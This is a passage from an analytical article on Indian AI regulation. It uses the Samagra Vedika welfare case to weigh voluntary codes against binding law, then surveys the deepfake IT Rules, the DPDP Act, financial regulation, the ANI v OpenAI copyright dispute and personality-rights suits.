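The NASSCOM code would not have helped Bee. It covers only generative AI, and Samagra Vedika matches existing records. The state government ran the system, and no industry body could have made the government comply. NASSCOM's later Playbook does cover software that classifies people, and a developer who followed it might have tested for confusion between common names. But the Playbook is also voluntary, and it came out eight years after Telangana adopted the system.

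Suppose instead that a statute had required the state to notify people, explain its decision and review it before refusing or stopping their food. Bee's family would have learned, while they still had time to object, that the state thought they owned a car. The explanation would have included the registration number, which Bee had to find with a charity's help. An official reviewing the case would have compared the two names or visited the house, and the state would have had to show that the family owned the car.

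This would not have made the software more accurate. A review by the same office would not have been enough either, because the officials who admitted the first error then gave another wrong reason. Bee needed someone outside the department who could order it to issue the card, which is the practical case for IFF's ombudsman or tribunal. Home visits would also cost money, using up part of the "few hundred crores" (several billion rupees) a year that Posidex advertises as savings for a state.

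An Indian law would also have to cover officials who rely on a system's advice. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people contest "solely automated" decisions. A similar clause might have missed Bee's case, because an official in Telangana formally made the decision.

The Supreme Court ordered a remedy without any AI statute, which defenders of existing law can cite in their favour. "You cannot cancel before verification," the judges told the state (Chowdhury, 2022). But the order came six years after the state cancelled Bee's card, and a charity worker had to take the case to the country's highest court. IFF and its co-authors argue that existing law is also hard to use against hiring software. Several Indian laws forbid discrimination at work, but rejected applicants may not know that an algorithm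 assessed them. If they find out, they still have to gather the evidence, and a court has to decide whether the employer or the developer is responsible.

### Rules that Parliament never voted on

*From Guidelines to Law*, an opinion article published in September (Pattanaik, 2026), also begins with Bee's case. Pattanaik objects that almost all of India's AI rules rest on the IT Act and come from a single ministry, "without Parliament ever voting on them", which makes them easy to issue and "just as easy to reverse". His example is the March 2024 advisory, whose permission requirement was short-lived.

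An advisory is an extreme example because it is not a formal rule. The government has to lay rules under the IT Act before Parliament, which can annul them, although they take effect without a vote. Being able to change policy quickly can also be useful. The permission requirement was a mistake, and companies might have lived with it for years if Parliament had put it in a statute. An AI act would still leave many details to a ministry. Pattanaik's argument is strongest for basic rights such as notice and review, which a minister should not be able to withdraw in a fortnight. Technical standards can stay in rules that are easier to change.

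He also complains that nearly all existing rules target platforms and private companies, and wants a law that holds the state to the same standard. The government's plans may not go that far. In *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, a July report in Hindi for Business Standard, Ojha (2026) wrote that the new law might include a risk framework for companies launching AI services in India. A law limited to such companies would not have applied to the officials who refused Bee's card.

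### Soft law and weak enforcement

Pattanaik supports his case with the Global Index, in which Adams and colleagues assessed 135 countries on 17 policy topics, such as children's rights, transparency and public procurement. A researcher for each country answered up to 382 questions about what its government had done between November 2023 and September 2025, and a separate team reviewed the answers. For each topic a country's policies covered, the researchers recorded whether the policy was binding.

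In the Global South (developing economies), 78% of these cases were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Countries in the South had quickly widened their policies from an average of 2.5 topics in the first edition to 4.7, but almost entirely through soft law, which nobody can enforce. Only nine of the 76 cases where protection became enforceable between the two editions were in the South.

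The gap between North and South partly reflects how the Index counts. The EU AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains because the researchers counted it separately for each of 21 EU countries and for each topic. The Index measures what governments have written and done, not whether binding rules reduce harm. Its data end before India released the 2025 Guidelines and its February 2026 binding rules on deepfakes. Still, the figures show that India's reliance on voluntary measures is normal for a developing country.

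The same data support the objection that India might pass a law and then fail to enforce it. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were carrying out their policies in only 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. The most common activity was training, and only 28 countries had an independent oversight body. Advocates can reply that people could enforce a right to notice and review in court before a new regulator exists. But Bee's long wait shows how little this helps someone who needs food this month. Parliament would have to fund a complaints body along with the right, and probably start with a few uses such as welfare and policing.

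### Does IFF fear a broad AI law?

A broad law could also give the government more control over what people say online. When MeitY issued the deepfake rules, IFF said that AI technologies "do need to be regulated", but accused the government of expanding its censorship powers. IFF objected most to the new three-hour deadline for platforms to obey government takedown orders, which it said would leave no time for meaningful human review. It also thought the ban on deceptive synthetic content was broad enough to cover satire. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) carries the full statement.

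Other groups also objected to further draft amendments that spring. The Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, demanded their "unconditional withdrawal", and the Software Freedom Law Centre, India (SFLC.in) warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship", as IAPP reported. The Global Network Initiative, an international coalition on free expression and privacy, raised concerns about "executive overreach" in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026).

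IFF's position is consistent, because most of its demands would restrict the state's own use of AI. The government has so far done roughly the opposite. After the 2025 Guidelines came out, Amber Sinha observed that the only AI problem the government had singled out for regulation was deepfakes, a "politically sensitive issue". But IFF does not trust the government with the strong law it is asking for, so it needs the enforcing body to be independent of MeitY.

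A proposal from IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate carries a similar risk. They suggest, as an option for open debate, that generative AI companies keep safe harbour only if they follow best practices against harmful content. Whoever wrote those practices would gain influence over what chatbots may say. The ministry has already begun to discuss whether platforms should keep their safe harbour at all, according to an Indian Express report that SFLC.in (2026) responded to on 6 November.

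## What India's existing binding law covers

Supporters of voluntary codes argue, as the government did until 2026, that existing law already deals with most harm from AI. IFF sees large gaps. Each side can find support in the five bodies of law below, which bind social media platforms, lenders, stockbrokers and, from May 2027, most organisations that handle personal data. These laws offer much less to people whom a government department has wrongly rejected because of a computer's output, as happened in Telangana with Samagra Vedika.

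| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | Enforcement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT Rules on synthetic content | Online platforms | Label realistic AI media and remove unlawful content fast | Loss of safe harbour | AI that makes decisions about people |
| DPDP Act | Most organisations handling digital personal data | Have consent or another legal ground, and keep data accurate and secure | Data Protection Board, with fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees | No right to an explanation; broad exemptions for the state |
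| Financial regulation | Banks, other lenders, brokers, advisers | Answer for decisions and tools, including bought-in ones | Fines and limits on business | Little on testing for bias |
| Copyright | Anyone who copies protected work | Get permission unless an exception applies | Lawsuits by owners | Harms other than copying |
| Personality rights | Anyone who exploits another person's identity | Stop the imitation | Injunctions and damages | People who cannot afford to sue |

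### Synthetic content

In a March 2024 advisory, MeitY asked platforms to label AI-generated media. On 10 February 2026 the ministry made labelling compulsory by amending the IT Rules, and gave platforms ten days to prepare. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* warned that this left them very little time to change their procedures.

The amended rules define "synthetically generated information" as computer-generated or computer-altered audio or visual material that "appears to be real, authentic or true" and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. Routine edits such as colour correction don't count, and neither do documents or teaching materials made in good faith. Text alone is outside the definition, so the labelling requirement covers a fake video of a politician but not a chatbot's false answer about one.

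The duties vary with the service:

- A service that lets people generate synthetic media must label the results prominently and, where technically feasible, embed metadata that identifies where they came from. It must also try to block unlawful material, such as sexual images made without consent, forged documents and deceptive impersonations.
- A social media platform with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether their uploads are synthetic. It then has to check their answers by technical means and label what it finds, as Lexplosion's *MeitY notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code)* explains. Platforms may not strip out labels or metadata.
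- All platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or government notice. The limit used to be 36 hours.

Ordinary victims may benefit more from the deadline for complaints about nudity or impersonation. Platforms must now resolve these in two hours, down from 24, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself can file such a complaint for free and without a lawyer.

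The amendment sets no fine, so the main threat is the loss of safe harbour, which would expose a platform to claims under other laws, such as defamation. This is a strong deterrent for a company that hosts millions of posts, but a weaker one for a small foreign app with no staff or assets in India. It is also unclear how the threat applies to a company whose own model produces the content, because Parliament designed safe harbour for material that users post.

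IFF's free-speech objection follows from the same incentive. A platform risks losing its immunity if it leaves up an unlawful video, but risks little more than a user complaint if it removes lawful satire. With three hours to decide, a cautious platform will remove both. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* also raised concerns about due process and whether platforms can comply at all.

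The courts are still considering what the government can require of platforms. In a public interest case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court directed platforms to join Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send takedown notices. X asked the court in August to change that direction (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). In September the Supreme Court paused the case while it considered the government's request that it take over the case (Jain, *Supreme Court Stays Gujarat HC Proceedings In Plea To Regulate Deepfake*, 2026).

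### Personal data

Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, but companies do not yet have to follow most of it. In November 2025 MeitY announced that the Act would start in three stages. The provisions setting up the Data Protection Board took effect at once. The provisions on consent managers, registered services that help people keep track of their permissions, followed a year later. The main duties begin in mid-May 2027. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* gives the date as 14 May, while AMLEGALS's *DPDP Rules Notified* advises companies to be ready by 13 May.

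From then on, an organisation will need consent or another ground listed in the Act to process personal data. Consent must be free, specific and informed. A bank that wants to train a chatbot on its customers' messages would therefore have to explain this purpose and get their consent, unless another ground applied. The Act also covers foreign companies that process personal data to offer goods or services to people in India.

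Developers of large models are more interested in an exception for public data. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. If a woman describes her illness on her own public blog, a developer may train on the post without asking her. If her cousin posts the same story, the exception does not apply. Web-scraped training sets contain both kinds of post, and a developer can rarely tell them apart at scale. A second exception covers research and statistics, provided that nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work meets government standards. The Board will probably have to decide whether training a commercial model counts as research.

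The Act regulates less of what AI systems do with data once they have it. An organisation that is likely to use personal data for a decision that affects someone must keep that data complete, accurate and consistent. Large data users that the government designates as "significant" must carry out a yearly impact assessment and check that their algorithms are unlikely to endanger people's rights. But the Act gives people no right to an explanation of an automated decision or to a human review of it. The government may also exempt startups, including those that score loan applicants, from the accuracy duty.

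The Act gives the state wider exemptions. The central government can exempt any agency for reasons such as national security and public order, which could put police facial recognition beyond the Act's reach. Welfare departments have no such general exemption, but they can often process data for benefits without fresh consent. The duty to keep data accurate should apply to a welfare system such as Samagra Vedika. However, the right to correct data covers only data that people consented to share, so it may not help with records that officials take from other government databases.

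The Board can impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees for poor security and up to 500 million rupees for most other breaches. AMLEGALS notes that the Board should finish an inquiry within six months, though it can extend this by three months at a time. The fines go to the government, not to the victims. Until May 2027, a section of the IT Act allows people to claim compensation from a company whose negligence exposes their sensitive data. The DPDP Act will then repeal that section, so the Board will be able to fine a careless AI company, but victims will no longer be able to claim compensation under the IT Act.

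The Hindu (2025) reported that the government had immediately brought into force a "much-resisted" amendment to the Right to Information Act, which makes it easier for officials to withhold documents containing personal information. This reduced the public's ability to examine government decisions, while most of the public's new data rights were not due to take effect for another 18 months.

### Banks, lenders and brokers

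Financial regulators have gone further than most, but the document that gets the most attention is not binding. In August 2025 a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) published its report on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI). MeitY's committee later borrowed the report's seven sutras for the 2025 Guidelines. The RBI committee made 26 recommendations, including that the boards of financial firms approve an AI policy and that firms audit their systems, report incidents and tell customers when they are dealing with AI. It also suggested that supervisors be lenient about a firm's first mistake if the firm had proper safeguards. A bank has to follow these recommendations only if the RBI writes them into its directions.

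The RBI's older and more general rules apply to AI. Its fair practices code requires banks to give rejected loan applicants the main reasons in writing, whether a manager or a model made the decision. Under its 2025 directions on digital lending, lenders may collect only the data they need, with the borrower's explicit consent, and are responsible for the apps and contractors they use. The RBI can fine a lender or restrict its business.

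A rejected applicant thus has more rights against a bank than NASSCOM's Playbook would give them against a developer. But a bank can give "low credit score" as a reason without showing whether its model treats rural women or Muslims unfairly. The general rules on giving reasons don't require a bank to compare its error rates across groups. Customers can take many complaints to the RBI's ombudsman, but under the 2021 version of the scheme the ombudsman could not review a lender's commercial judgment, which probably ruled out most complaints about refused loans.

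The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, has a binding rule written specifically for AI. Since February 2025, any firm it regulates that uses AI tools has been "solely responsible" for three things:

1. the privacy, security and integrity of investors' data;
2. the output of the tools that it relies on;
3. compliance with the law.

The rule applies however little the firm uses AI, and whether it built the tool or bought it. If a broker licenses a trading model from an American company and the model places orders that clients never authorised, the broker is still responsible to SEBI, though it may be able to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract. Investment advisers and research analysts must also tell their clients to what extent they use AI.

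SEBI could enforce the rule with its ordinary powers, which at the time included fines of up to 10 million rupees and the suspension of a firm's registration. The rule is binding but short, and it requires little paperwork and no elaborate definition of AI. It establishes who is responsible for a failure but not how firms should prevent one. In June 2025, SEBI proposed more detailed guidelines covering testing, monitoring and fairness, with lighter duties for firms that use AI only internally.

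### Copyright and ANI v OpenAI

The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. ANI says OpenAI used its material without permission to train ChatGPT and to answer users' questions. It asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from storing, reproducing or otherwise using ANI's work while the case continued.

Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, describe this as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted work infringes copyright. Srivastava, in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*, sets out the judge's reasoning:

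- On training, he relied on section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which allows "fair dealing" with a work for private or personal use, including research. OpenAI keeps the copied text to itself and does not give the public access to it.
- On answers, he considered retrieval-augmented generation, in which the chatbot looks up documents when a user asks a question and writes a reply based on them. The replies were not substantially similar to ANI's articles, and ANI had not shown that ChatGPT had memorised its work and repeated it.
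- On the balance of harm, he thought an injunction would hurt OpenAI, Indian developers and the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, many of them for free.

The first point is the most open to challenge because, even if OpenAI's copies are private, it sells a product made with them. ANI argues on appeal that section 52 lists specific exceptions and does not allow commercial exploitation on this scale, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, a law-school centre, had answered this argument before the ruling. Its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* pointed out that someone may copy a textbook to study from and later earn money from what they learned. The analogy is weaker for a company that copies millions of works and sells a service that may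 compete with their authors.

OpenAI won in July but has filed its own challenge. It objects to a finding that could let Indian publishers sue over training on servers abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). The appeals were due before the court on 5 December. The July decision is provisional, and Thyagarajan stresses in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that developers could still need a licence in some cases.

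The government has been considering a different approach, "One Nation, One License, One Payment", which a committee set up by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed in December 2025. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and the owner could not refuse. Once a developer earned money from its model, it would pay a percentage of its global revenue to a central non-profit body. That body would pass the money to organisations for each type of work, such as music or writing, which would pay registered creators. The scheme would also cover past training.

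MeitY supported the idea, but NASSCOM, which had a seat on the committee, did not. In a dissent of 17 August 2025, it asked for a "text and data mining" exception, which would let developers train without paying on works they could lawfully access. Owners could opt out through a machine-readable notice for works on public web pages, or through contract terms for everything else (BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*). NASSCOM was asking Parliament to change a binding law because a voluntary code cannot protect its members from a copyright suit. As long as the July ruling stands, developers have much of what NASSCOM wanted, and owners have no statutory opt-out.

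The Cyril Shroff Centre doubted that the licence would do much for creators, because even a large sum divided among millions of them might leave each with very little. It also expected developers to avoid the scheme by training abroad, on the view that the Copyright Act does not apply outside India, a question OpenAI has now put to the court. The July ruling creates another difficulty for DPIIT, because if training is already lawful, developers do not need the licence unless Parliament makes them pay anyway. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but had still not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

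### Personality rights

India has no statute on personality rights. Judges have developed them from the right to privacy, the law against passing off (falsely suggesting that someone endorses a product) and performers' rights under the Copyright Act. Several film stars and singers have used personality rights against AI imitations.

Arijit Singh, one of India's most popular playback singers, sued Codible Ventures and others in the Bombay High Court in 2024. Some of the defendants offered AI tools that could turn any recording into an imitation of his voice. Others used his name or image to sell goods or attract an audience. He argued that they were exploiting his identity without his consent, and said he had deliberately avoided endorsing brands for years.

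On 26 July 2024 Justice R. I. Chagla granted a temporary injunction before hearing the defendants. He held that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's, without permission, violates the celebrity's personality rights. He ordered the defendants to stop using Singh's name, voice, singing style and likeness, and to take down the offending material. The order applied to the makers of the tools as well as the people who posted the fake songs, and the court did not need an AI statute to issue it.

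An ordinary teacher whose voice someone has cloned would find it hard to bring a case like the celebrities'. She would need a lawyer to draft the suit, identify the defendants and list the links for removal, and someone to watch for new copies. The Delhi High Court, which hears many of these cases, generally takes new civil suits only if they are worth more than 20 million rupees. She could go to a lower court, but much of the reasoning in the celebrity cases concerns the commercial value of fame, and her voice has little commercial value. She might do better to argue privacy or defamation. A victory would bind the people she sued, but the next victim of the same tool might have to bring a new suit.

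Her quickest remedy is the two-hour complaint under the IT Rules, which can get a clip removed but cannot get her compensation or shut down the tool that made it. Judges have begun to direct celebrities to platform complaints too. In November 2025, in a suit by the actor Ajay Devgn, the Delhi High Court said that people should complain to the platforms before asking a judge for an urgent order.
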